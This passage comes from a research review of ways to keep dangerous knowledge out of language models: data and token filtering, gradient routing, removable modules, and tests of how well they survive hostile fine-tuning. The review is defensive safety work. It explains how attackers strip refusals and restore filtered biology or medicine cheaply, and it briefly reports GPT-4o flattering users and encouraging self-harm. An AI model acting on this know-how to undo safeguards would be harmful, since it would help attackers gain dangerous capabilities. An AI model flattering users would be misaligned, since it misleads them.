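O'Brien's team point out that a person who can find the right document could simply read it, so a model that merely repeats it adds little. This is reassuring for a model that can only look up answers, but a more capable one could explain a paper that its user doesn't understand or combine several papers into a plan. The missing facts would then matter less than the model's ability to reason about them. Companies that keep their weights private could make use of the same weakness by connecting a filtered model to a library of the missing material for trusted users only.

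The team also tried teaching the models false biology. Claude rewrote the excluded papers with either errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice or a jumble of irrelevant school biology, and the team mixed the results into the annealing data. The models then relearned the real material slightly more slowly, judging by the multiple-choice test. But on the other tests, the false documents raised scores more often than they lowered them.

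O'Brien and colleagues suggest two reasons. The documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject's vocabulary to guess better. Claude also rewrote each paper separately, so its errors were probably too inconsistent for the models to learn a false belief from them.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Deleting whole documents is wasteful when only a sentence or two is dangerous. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead, aiming for a model with knowledge of biology but not medicine. A document classifier flagged 18% of their training documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were about medicine. The classifier also missed medical tokens in many other documents, since only about 23% of all documents contained none. An article on hydroponic farming, for example, may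 mention a food-borne illness in passing.

Their milder method, loss masking, changes the ordinary training loss to

L = −Σ r(t) log p(token t | everything before it)

where r(t) is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The model still reads the medical words as context for what follows, but never practises predicting them. The stricter method, removal, also replaces each medical token with a blank marker, so the model doesn't see it at all. This leaves gaps in the text, but the model can no longer learn about medicine by reading it as context.

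Someone first has to label the tokens, which is harder than labelling documents. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, the same kind of tool as in BLOCK-EM, and found 600 medical features in a model's activations. They counted a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it strongly. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with a weaker response, so it could cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. Running this on a whole pretraining corpus would take far too much compute, so they used the labels to train a much smaller classifier that reads the text in both directions.

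The comparison between token filtering and document filtering used models with 521 million weights and filters that removed from 3% to 50% of all tokens. At any given level of damage to medical ability, token filtering did less damage to biology, because a document filter that removes most of the medical text also removes much of the related biology.

After either kind of filtering, the largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, scored close to chance on two medical exams, while their scores in the humanities and in science outside biology and medicine stayed about the same. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly. It also made the models' written answers to health questions correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's, a larger drop than document filtering caused. In one answer, a model trained with masked tokens gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes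 of botulism, a form of food poisoning.

In the experiments, filtering that began 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start. Small increases in labelling errors also weakened it considerably. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by deleting more text, but the model then needs more training to regain its general ability.

### What the 7,000-fold slowdown measures

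Rathi and Radford report that token removal slowed the largest model's learning of medicine by a factor of more than 7,000. The figure compares two training budgets:

slowdown = (compute used to train the filtered model) / (compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well)

The filtered model was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both fractions shrank as model size increased.

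A ratio this large can correspond to a moderate difference in loss, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Suppose loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Cutting compute 7,000-fold then raises loss by 56%, and cutting it 30-fold raises loss by 19%.

The exact figure also seems to rely on extrapolation. Compute in these experiments grows roughly with the square of model size, so an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute would have about 22 million weights, while the smallest model in the comparison had 61 million.

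More importantly, the slowdown doesn't measure an attacker's work, because an attacker starts from the finished model, which already knows English and a great deal of science, and can train it on nothing but medical text. Rathi and Radford measured this work separately by counting the tokens of medical text each 1.8-billion-weight model needed to match the unfiltered one. Token removal required 13 times as many tokens as the unlearning method RMU, loss masking 3 times as many and document filtering 1.5 times as many. Token removal is therefore clearly more durable than RMU, but RMU is a weak defence to begin with.

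### Confining knowledge to removable weights

All of these filters depend on good labels. A developer who also wants a version with the filtered knowledge, perhaps for vaccine researchers, has to train a second model. Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed a way to avoid both problems in *Gradient Routing* (2024). They let the model train on the dangerous text but control which part of the network learns from it, so the developer can delete that part later. They multiply the gradients for each piece of data by a mask, usually of ones and zeros, that blocks learning in the rest of the network.

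Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method. They reserve a few attention heads and a small share of the feed-forward units in every layer for the dangerous subject. In simplified form, each training step on a text x changes weight i by

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η mᵢ(x) gᵢ(x)

where η is the learning rate, gᵢ is the gradient and mᵢ is 1 if the text may change that weight and 0 if it may not. The treatment of each text depends on its label:

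| Label | Weights the model uses to predict the text | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Ordinary | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| None | All | All |

The rule for ordinary text teaches the model to manage without its reserved weights. At the end, the developer sets those weights to zero.

Localization's main advantage over filtering is in handling dangerous text that has no label. A filter lets such text into the training data, and the whole network learns from it. With localization, the reserved weights already specialize in the subject, so they tend to learn most of what the unlabelled text contains, an effect Cloud's team called absorption. Shilov and colleagues tested it with children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million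 tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens. In effect, 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, though all of these models are tiny.

In a more realistic test, they trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. At any given level of general ability, localization left the model worse at biology than either of two filters did, even though the stricter filter also dropped every article on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Filters that work on whole articles can't catch the biology in articles on other subjects. Localization made general training about 5% less efficient.

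An attacker had to fine-tune the model on 92 million tokens of biology to bring it back to the level of an unfiltered one, as many as for the strict filter and seven times as many as for RMU. This is about two-thirds of all the biology in the original training data, so the attacker was close to teaching the subject from scratch. Part of this resistance may come from the model's slightly lower general ability. When the team compared it with a less trained model that had the weaker filter and the same general ability, the difference between the two disappeared in the later stages of fine-tuning.

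### Several models from one training run

Before the developer deletes the reserved weights, the model knows the dangerous subject, and afterwards it doesn't. One training run can therefore produce both a restricted and an unrestricted model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended this to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer, beside the main feed-forward block. The layer's output is

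h_out = E₁(h_in) + Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

where E₁ is the main block, the other Eᵢ are the modules, and mᵢ is 1 for a module that is switched on and 0 for one that is off. Four modules give 16 possible combinations. With filtering, each combination would need its own training run.

The team scored how much a model knows by the fraction of its training an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss. In a test on children's stories, a model with its alien-encounter module switched on scored 0.99 on stories about aliens, about as good as a fully trained ordinary model. It scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines, whose module was off, compared with 0.65 for a model that had never seen a deadline story. Scores for unwanted subjects stay well above zero because much of the skill needed to predict any story is general English.

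They then trained a model with 800 million weights on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM nearly matched five separately filtered models with a fifth of the compute. This is somewhat surprising, because half the batches on the four subjects also updated the shared weights. Presumably the active module absorbed most of what was specific to its subject.

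The team also trained a model on filtered data and then taught it each subject through a separate LoRA adapter. This simpler method did about as well in this test, but the adapters interfered with one another when several were active, while GRAM's modules did not. GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. When the team labelled only half of the data, GRAM's average score on the unwanted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. On virology, the results held for models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, although the team trained the two largest sizes only once.

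Roland and colleagues tested GRAM's resistance to fine-tuning with only about half a million tokens per subject. O'Brien's team used some 600 times as many, so GRAM remains largely untested against a determined attacker. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether later safety training would blur the separation between modules. Switching a module off gives no protection once the weights are public, because anyone can turn it back on, so a developer who releases such a model has to delete the dangerous modules first.

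### Why filtering works better for knowledge than for attitudes

Filtering has done much less to change how a model behaves. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini and colleagues tried to shape behaviour during pretraining, partly by removing toxic and otherwise harmful text from the data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than unfiltered ones, even after both had gone through safety training. Another group found the same. Maini's team concluded that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

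O'Brien's team ran further tests on two of Maini's models, each with 1.7 billion weights. After 1,218 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the versions trained on filtered data were on average only slightly safer than the others. They were much more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of harmful answers. Circuit breaking protected the models well, but training them to give harmful answers full of mistakes did not.

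O'Brien and colleagues reconcile this with their own results by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. A technical fact is precise, and a model can learn it only from the few documents that contain it. Propensities such as toxicity or a willingness to help with a crime don't depend on any particular fact. A model that has learned ordinary English can write an insult using words from harmless sentences, and a model that has learned to follow instructions can follow harmful ones. A filter would have to remove most of the language to remove the sources of these behaviours.

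The team offer this as a hypothesis, and the two sets of experiments they compared also differ in other ways. The models in the knowledge experiments were four times larger and had no chat training, and the attacks were different.

Developers can also shape behaviour by adding to the pretraining data instead of removing parts of it. Rathi and Radford place *Safety Pretraining* among methods that encourage good behaviour, for example by marking toxic text with special tokens or by using human feedback during pretraining. A model trained on marked text still sees the toxic examples, but it can learn to distinguish them from other text. O'Brien's team compared only filtered and unfiltered data, so their tests don't show whether behaviour taught this way survives fine-tuning.

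Another approach is localization, which *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies to behaviour that a model picks up during reinforcement learning. An adapter absorbs the unwanted behaviour during training, much as an inoculation prompt does, and the developer removes the adapter before deployment. The experiments used models with up to 8 billion weights in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning.

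A developer who filters out dangerous knowledge will usually still want the model to refuse questions about it, since a confident wrong answer can also do harm. A model can learn to recognize and refuse questions about a filtered subject, but how well it does so may depend on the filtering method. Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained on data with medical tokens removed refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

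Their explanation is that, after token removal, a model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones to refuse medical questions. This doesn't work for toxic text, because its words are familiar from other contexts. It would also limit how precisely a developer can control refusals. In a test on small models, those trained with token filtering were much worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer probably couldn't train a filtered model to refuse questions about one and answer questions about the other.

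## How durable is pretraining filtering, and what does it cost to undo?

The Deep Ignorance models withstood about 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning, far more than any earlier models protected by hardening or unlearning. But each step takes only a few seconds of rented computing time on a model of this size, so running 10,000 of them takes little work.

### The price of one attack

O'Brien's team needed roughly 17 hours for four fine-tuning runs on two H200s, which are high-end AI chips. From this, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run of full fine-tuning takes close to 10 chip-hours, or $50 at $5 per chip-hour.

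A rule of thumb gives nearly the same figure. Training a network with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so

cost ≈ (6ND / operations a chip completes per hour) × price per hour

The attack on a model with 6.9 billion weights uses 305 million tokens and takes 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. At the chip speed and $4 hourly price that Maiwald's team use for their own experiments, it takes about 10 hours and costs $42. By the same calculation, the model's original training cost about $75,000, or 1,800 times as much.

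An attacker might need more than one $50 run. Trying 40 combinations of settings, as Hossain's team did in TamperBench, would cost about $2,000. It is also unclear whether a single run is enough to undo the filtering. Maiwald and colleagues treat the attack as long enough to recover the lost performance, but O'Brien's team reported that the filtered models resisted it throughout. The $50 estimate also assumes that the attacker already has suitable data.

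### Protein models trained without viruses

Maiwald's team directly measured the cost of full recovery in a different kind of model, a protein language model. Such a model learns to predict hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, from the rest of the sequence. Developers usually publish the weights of these models. The developers of one such model, ESM3-open, left a large set of viral proteins out of its training data as a precaution.

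The team trained models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, using a common design called ESM-2. At each size, they trained one model on the full collection of about 50 million proteins and others on filtered versions. The narrowest filter removed only families of viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the sequences). The widest removed all viral proteins and their close non-viral relatives (4.8%).

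The first two result columns below show how much worse a model performed when the filter removed all viral proteins but kept the relatives. The first gives the increase in the model's loss when predicting hidden amino acids in viral proteins. The second gives the change in agreement, on a scale from −1 to 1, between its ranking of viral mutations and laboratory measurements. The last column gives how much computing it took to undo the widest filter, as measured by the prediction of hidden amino acids.

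| Model size | Increase in loss (nats) | Change in agreement on mutations | Cost of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | under $0.15 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | $1.00–1.50 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | $47–79 |

An increase of 0.173 nats in loss means the model typically gave the correct amino acid about 16% less probability. On non-viral proteins, the loss changed by no more than 0.008 nats at any size.

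Filtering reduced agreement on viral mutations more in larger models. Between the smallest and largest sizes, agreement rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models but by only 0.071 for the filtered ones. On non-viral mutations, it rose by about 0.23 for both.

The effect of filtering varied widely between virus families, which the averages don't show. At 3 billion weights, retroviruses alone accounted for about 78% of the total increase in loss. They were also the only family for which the team could be confident that predictions about mutations had become worse. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, which may explain why filtering affected that family most. For many other families, filtering had a much smaller effect than the table suggests.

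### What fine-tuning restored

The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins excluded from their pretraining data, until they performed as well as unfiltered models of the same size. The largest model needed 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, a wide range because the team scored it at only four points during the run. Its predictions about mutations recovered sooner, for about $16 to $23.

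Fine-tuning did little damage to performance on non-viral proteins. In the model with 650 million weights, it raised the loss on these proteins by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, while closing a gap of 0.36 to 0.44 nats on viral ones. When the team trained the restored 3-billion-weight model further on laboratory data, it performed almost identically to the unfiltered one.

Fine-tuning on data that the filter allowed also restored some of the missing knowledge. The team fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only, and its agreement on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the original gap, although the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead. Wikipedia articles did not have this effect on the Deep Ignorance models, presumably because they were much less related to the missing subject. A company that fine-tunes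 a filtered model on a neighbouring subject may therefore restore more of the filtered knowledge than it expects.

These results come from one training run per model. The runs were shorter than those of the original ESM-2 models, and the effect of filtering was still growing when they ended, so longer training might have increased it. But the team used only ordinary fine-tuning to try to undo the filtering, and a more efficient attack may exist.

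### Do larger models hold out longer?

In the protein study, recovery cost roughly 50 times as much for the 3-billion-weight model as for a model one-twentieth its size. If that trend continued, recovery for a model with 300 billion weights would cost very roughly $10,000 to $70,000. Nobody has tested this, but Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

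In the protein models, the share of pretraining tokens needed for recovery grew with model size. Rathi and Radford reported what looks like the opposite trend in language models whose pretraining data had been filtered to remove medical content. Their larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover medical capability, measured as a share of pretraining compute.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the two teams set their training budgets. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more data, while Maiwald's team trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens. If a model ten times larger needs three times as many tokens to recover, the share of its pretraining budget needed for recovery is three times the smaller model's when both have the same budget, but less than a third of it when the larger model has ten times the budget.

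This can't be the whole explanation, because the number of tokens doesn't always grow with model size. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data for models with 113 million to 1 billion weights, and increased the training data in proportion to model size. They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting such text. The number fell with model size, from 130,000 to 100,000. Protein sequences and medical prose may behave differently.

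### Adding suppression to filtering

Glarou and Jaggi asked whether a developer could make recovery harder by using the deleted documents for gradient ascent as well as leaving them out of ordinary training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, their method takes one gradient ascent step on some of those documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them. Gradient ascent tends to damage a finished model, but here ordinary training continues between the ascent steps.

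The table shows how much medical text was needed for recovery, in thousands of tokens. In this test, RMU, the unlearning method, was used in addition to document filtering.

| Model size | Document filtering | With RMU afterwards | Token filtering | With suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130 | 170 | 160 | 390 |
| 224 million | 120 | 170 | 180 | 470 |
| 521 million | 120 | 160 | 180 | 1,580 |
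| 1 billion | 100 | 150 | 230 | 2,090 |

At the largest model size, suppression multiplied the attacker's work by about 20, raising its cost from about a fifth of a cent to four cents, with almost no change in the loss on general text. These models are small, and even the unfiltered model used to set the target has little medical knowledge, so the result matters mainly if the trend continues at larger sizes.

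The advantage was also smaller when the researchers continued the attack well past the recovery point. The suppressed model was still worse at medical questions than the model trained on filtered documents, but it ended up doing as well as the model trained on filtered tokens.

All the filtering figures in this table are far smaller than the 305 million tokens used in the Deep Ignorance attack. Some of the early improvement in predicting medical articles probably comes from learning how they are written, which takes far less text than learning medicine. Undoing token filtering took 1.5 times as much text as undoing RMU here, but 13 times as much in Rathi and Radford's largest model.

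### The filtered model in the February test

In their February 2026 recovery test, Rosati and colleagues counted the steps each model needed to score 60% on WMDP-Bio. They also tested the strong-filter Deep Ignorance model, which started at 40.8%.

| Learning rate | Steps | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the lowest rate in the test | not recovered after 510 | 47.6% |
| Thirty times the lowest rate | about 126 | 61.8% |

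The team left out lower rates because even the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model learned too little at them. At the highest rate, the filtered model lasted about twice as long as TAR, the most durable of the earlier defences. But the other defences all started from Llama models, and the test results didn't include the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference came from filtering.

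As with the earlier defences, the result depended on the attacker's settings. In an appendix, the team report that after they changed other settings, the filtered model passed 60% in around 200 steps, even at the lower of the two rates. They suggest that filtering may have obscured the direction in which training should move the weights.

The 126-step and 10,000-step results conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams trained their models on different data. O'Brien's team used scientific papers. Rosati's team used about 1,000 of the WMDP-Bio questions and tested the models on the rest. Those questions contain clues that have nothing to do with biology, so a model that scores above 60% after this training has learned something about the benchmark, but perhaps less about dangerous biology.

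### Why zero information doesn't guarantee slow recovery

A perfectly filtered model contains no information about the missing facts, but Rosati and colleagues proved in October 2026 that this absence alone can't guarantee the model will be slow to learn them.

One of their examples has only two weights, a and b. The input x is either 1 or −1, the right answer is x itself, and the model outputs abx. Its loss is

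½(ab − 1)²

If a = 0 and b = 1, the model always outputs 0. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 changes a by −(ab − 1)b = 1, which makes the model perfect. If both weights start at 0, the model also always outputs 0, but both gradients are 0, so gradient descent never changes the weights. Two models that contain no information about the right answer can therefore differ in whether gradient descent can teach it to them.

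The first model recovers quickly because its input already contains everything the task needs. A language model with a gap in its biology is in a similar but far less extreme position, because it has still learned English, chemistry and the rest of biology.

The general argument uses function-preserving changes to the weights, like those in SpecDef. Such a change leaves the information in a model untouched but can make training faster or slower. Suppose someone promises that every model with a given amount of information takes at least B steps to recover. The promise then has to hold for every equivalent version of the model, so

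B ≤ recovery time of the fastest equivalent version

In one experiment, researchers removed two news categories from BERT-Tiny, a very small language model. The model needed 280 steps to recover, while a version with identical outputs needed only 25. They ran this comparison with only one random seed.

The theorem shows that a developer can't infer slow recovery from the absence of information alone. The developer also has to know something about how training will change the model. The theorem doesn't show that filtered models recover quickly.

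### The re-test of Deep Ignorance

Rosati and colleagues then applied the idea to the Deep Ignorance models. They rescaled the filtered model's weights to speed up its training and the unfiltered model's weights to slow its training down, without changing either model's outputs. They trained each version on 1,173 WMDP-Bio questions for 293 steps and tested it on another 100. The figures are medians or averages over three runs.

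| Model | Steps to 60% on training questions | Final score, training questions | Final score, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, slowed down | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, sped up | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

As released, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered one. The sped-up filtered model matched the unfiltered model on the training questions, and the slowed-down unfiltered model learned more slowly than both versions of the filtered model. Rosati's team conclude that O'Brien's tamper-resistance results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization", meaning that they depend on which of many equivalent sets of weights the developer released.

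That claim is stronger than the experiment can support. The sped-up filtered model matched the unfiltered one on questions they were training on, where memorizing answers helps. On new questions, it was still six points behind. There were only 100 of these, so chance could explain the gap, as well as much of the 8.7-point gain from speeding up the filtered model. The results on new questions therefore don't show whether any of the filter's advantage survived rescaling.

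The choice of models to compare is a bigger problem. Both an attacker and the theorem are concerned with the fastest version of each model. The team sped up only the filtered model, but the unfiltered one might have become faster too. No attacker would slow down the unfiltered model, though doing so shows that a developer can imitate some of the effect of filtering.

All the runs used the same simple optimizer and learning rate and lasted 293 steps. Rosati's team note that their exact result about training speed holds for plain gradient descent and that other optimizers need their own analysis. The re-test didn't repeat O'Brien's attacks, which were more than 30 times longer and used papers instead of test questions. The re-test also doesn't explain why training on Wikipedia restored nothing in the filtered models.

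The re-test weakens one inference from the original results. A filtered model may learn more slowly than an unfiltered one partly because of how its weights are scaled, so a developer who compares only the released versions can't tell how much of the delay comes from missing knowledge. Rosati's team are more cautious in their discussion than in their introduction, and say their result limits what developers can certify but doesn't make filtering useless.

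Before the re-test, some of the Deep Ignorance authors were cautious about how much filtering could achieve. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and others wrote that changes to training data could make models safer, and listed them among the field's open problems.

### Attackers who lack data or skill

The prices above cover only computing time. Maiwald and colleagues left out an attacker's cost of finding the right data. They consider this reasonable for protein models, because most of the relevant sequences are public, but warn that the omission may not be reasonable for other models and kinds of data.

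The material needed to undo filtering in a language model may be public but still hard to assemble. O'Brien's team relied on expert labels to identify papers to exclude. Someone who knows the field well could make a similar selection, but a novice, who has more to gain from a restored model, is less able to judge which papers would restore it.

Filtering would protect more if attackers couldn't get the data at all. In the protein study, models with 650 million weights that were trained without certain viral families were worse mainly at those families, so training on related viruses had not made up for the missing data. Maiwald's team see this as encouraging for proposals to control access to sensitive biological data, since without that data a filtered model would be hard to restore however cheap computing became. Such controls can do little about sequences and papers that are already public.

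Attackers' lack of skill gives weaker protection. Maiwald and colleagues point out that some attackers may currently be unable to fine-tune a language model, but this should become less of an obstacle as AI systems get better at programming. And once one capable person restores a model and publishes the new weights, others can use it without the data, the skill or the $50.

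## Who controls each safeguard, and what changes when weights are released?

How much a safeguard protects depends on who controls the model as well as on how the safeguard works.

API providers and hosting platforms also have some control, along with the developer, the customer and the person who downloads the weights. An API provider runs a model on its own servers. The provider is often the developer, but it can be another company, such as Amazon, which has offered fine-tuning of an Anthropic model. A hosting platform such as Hugging Face stores models that people upload for others to download.

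### Who can apply, check, pay for and remove each safeguard

| Safeguard | Who can apply it | Who can check it | Who pays for it | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering pretraining data | Developer | Developer; others can only test the finished model | Developer | Anyone able to train the model on the missing material |
| Hardening or unlearning | Developer | Developer; anyone with the weights, by attacking them | Developer, and users through lost ability | Anyone with the weights |
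| Refusal training | Developer, or anyone who fine-tunes the model later | Anyone who can send the model requests | Whoever does the training | Anyone with the weights; a customer, if the provider's checks fail |
| Screening data and constraining a fine-tuning run | Whoever runs the job | Whoever runs the job; a customer sees only the result | Provider, and customers through fees or weaker results | Whoever runs the job |
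| Filters on requests and answers | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model; users, by probing | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model |
| Checks on customers and their use | API provider | API provider | API provider | API provider |
| Taking down modified copies | Hosting platform | Anyone who searches the platform | Hosting platform | Anyone who uploads a copy elsewhere |

The provider runs any training job on a closed model. After the weights are released, the person the safeguard is supposed to restrain can also run one, and nobody else can add a KL anchor or extra safety examples to that person's training.

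Releasing weights makes some safeguards easier to check. Outsiders could find the weaknesses of RepNoise and TAR because they could attack the weights as often as they liked, which a fine-tuning API rarely allows. Filtering is harder to verify, since outsiders can't tell from the weights which documents the developer left out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues, notes that developers' documentation often omits how much data they filtered and what the filtering cost.

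The party that pays for a safeguard often isn't the one that benefits. A developer that hardens its weights bears the expense and may lose users to a rival whose model is more capable or easier to fine-tune, but most of the benefit goes to strangers.

### What a release changes

Developers of closed models rely heavily on safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests and staff who investigate suspicious accounts. Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who has the weights can switch such filters off. OpenAI has published an open-weight classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, which according to Heise's *OpenAI Releases New Open-Weight Reasoning Model* lets companies set their own limits on what their applications may do. It helps companies that want limits, but each company decides whether to install it.

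Releasing a model's weights also takes away the developer's ability to withdraw a flawed version. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month when Casper's team wrote. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open model, but people who prefer the old one can keep it.

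Decisions about pretraining data affect every copy of a released model, but they apply only to that first release. Another developer can retrain the model and publish it under a new name, and the original developer will need to filter the data again for its next model. Many developers in several countries often modify the same open model, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for a harmful version.

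Theft has the same effect as release, except that the developer has not planned for it. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It also warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and that some developers have made no public commitments on security. Closed models are on average more capable than open ones, so a thief would get a stronger model, and its developer may never have tested how it behaves after hostile fine-tuning.

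A company that keeps its weights private can rely on controlling the fine-tuning run only while its security holds. A stolen copy would still have the filtering and hardening, which gives closed developers some reason to use them too. The benefit would be small if a thief could undo them as easily as outside testers have undone most existing hardening.

### How OpenAI prepared gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Before release, it trained them to refuse harmful requests, filtered dangerous material, especially on biological threats, out of their pretraining text, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. It did not harden the weights against fine-tuning.

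Reducing the biology data in gpt-oss's training seems to have achieved little. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data it had not reduced in this way. After the same further training to remove refusals, the two models did about equally well on biology questions. Casper and colleagues list this as a case of ineffective filtering and contrast it with the success of Deep Ignorance. The contrast suggests that the effectiveness of filtering depends heavily on how a developer does it.

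Halving a dataset is much milder than deleting everything a filter flags. Suppose a fact appears in n documents and each has an even chance of staying in the training data. The chance that at least one stays is

1 − (1/2)ⁿ

which is already about 97% for five documents. A model that sees a fact less often may learn it less well, but it will still see most facts that several documents mention.

OpenAI found the result somewhat reassuring and suggested that attackers might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text. That is reasonable if the removed text was mostly redundant. But the company also filtered out the most dangerous documents, and the comparison with o4-mini doesn't show what adding those back would do. The paper lists this as an untested way an attacker might get further.

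### Fine-tuning its own model for harm

Since refusals were unlikely to survive, OpenAI used a method it calls malicious fine-tuning to test how dangerous the model could become without them. The company assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software, the ability to collect specialized data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could train the model much further but could not build a comparable one from scratch.

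The team trained a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b further, which brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero while preserving its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, where it could browse the web, and separately in cybersecurity, where it practised on 264 challenges from hacking contests.

The standard for comparison was the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities. A model reaches this level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3, its closed reasoning model, to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity.

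On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and did worse on the others. It passed the human expert baseline on long written answers about biological threats, but did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, however, it and o3 performed about equally on average. The fine-tuned model also scored three to five points above DeepSeek R1, a leading open-weight model of the time, even when R1 could browse the web.

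Cybersecurity training helped very little. The model's score on professional-level contest challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. OpenAI blamed general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too early on a promising approach. It estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably expose an intruder on a live system.

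METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the plan for these tests and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. According to OpenAI's model card, an internal Safety Advisory Group then reviewed the results and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either field. The company said the findings contributed to its decision to release the weights.

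### What such a test can justify

The test is better evidence than a refusal rate, which describes only the model as released. It supports the specific claim that in mid-2025, a well-funded team with some of the best training methods in the industry could not push this model past a level OpenAI considered acceptable. The result is also reassuring about most attackers, who have less money and skill than that team.

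OpenAI easily removed gpt-oss's refusals, so its test doesn't show that the model resists tampering. The remaining safeguard was OpenAI's judgement that the model without refusals was not dangerous enough to withhold. A developer whose model reached High under the same test would need another safeguard or have to keep the weights private.

The result could also underestimate what attackers can do. The training data was fairly small and left out important skills, including finding previously unknown flaws in real software. OpenAI used simple tools, although other researchers had got better results from systems that divide a task among several agents. Most of the biology tests were harmless substitutes for steps in creating a threat, so their scores are only indirect evidence about the real steps.

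OpenAI ran the test once, but the weights will remain available indefinitely. Training methods will improve, and an attacker in 2027 could use techniques that nobody had in 2025. If a repeat of the test gives a different answer, the developer of a closed model can restrict access, but the developer of an open model can only warn people.

Because OpenAI would be unable to intervene after releasing gpt-oss, it gave more weight than in earlier releases to marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what existing technology already makes possible. On most biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI didn't maliciously fine-tune the other models, so it probably underestimated their capabilities and overstated gpt-oss's lead over them.

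But small increases can add up. If every developer may release a model that scores up to four points above the best open model on some test of dangerous ability, five releases could raise the best open model's score by 20 points. OpenAI warns about this, as do Bengio and colleagues. A fixed ceiling on absolute risk would prevent it, though a developer that respects the ceiling can't stop another from exceeding it.

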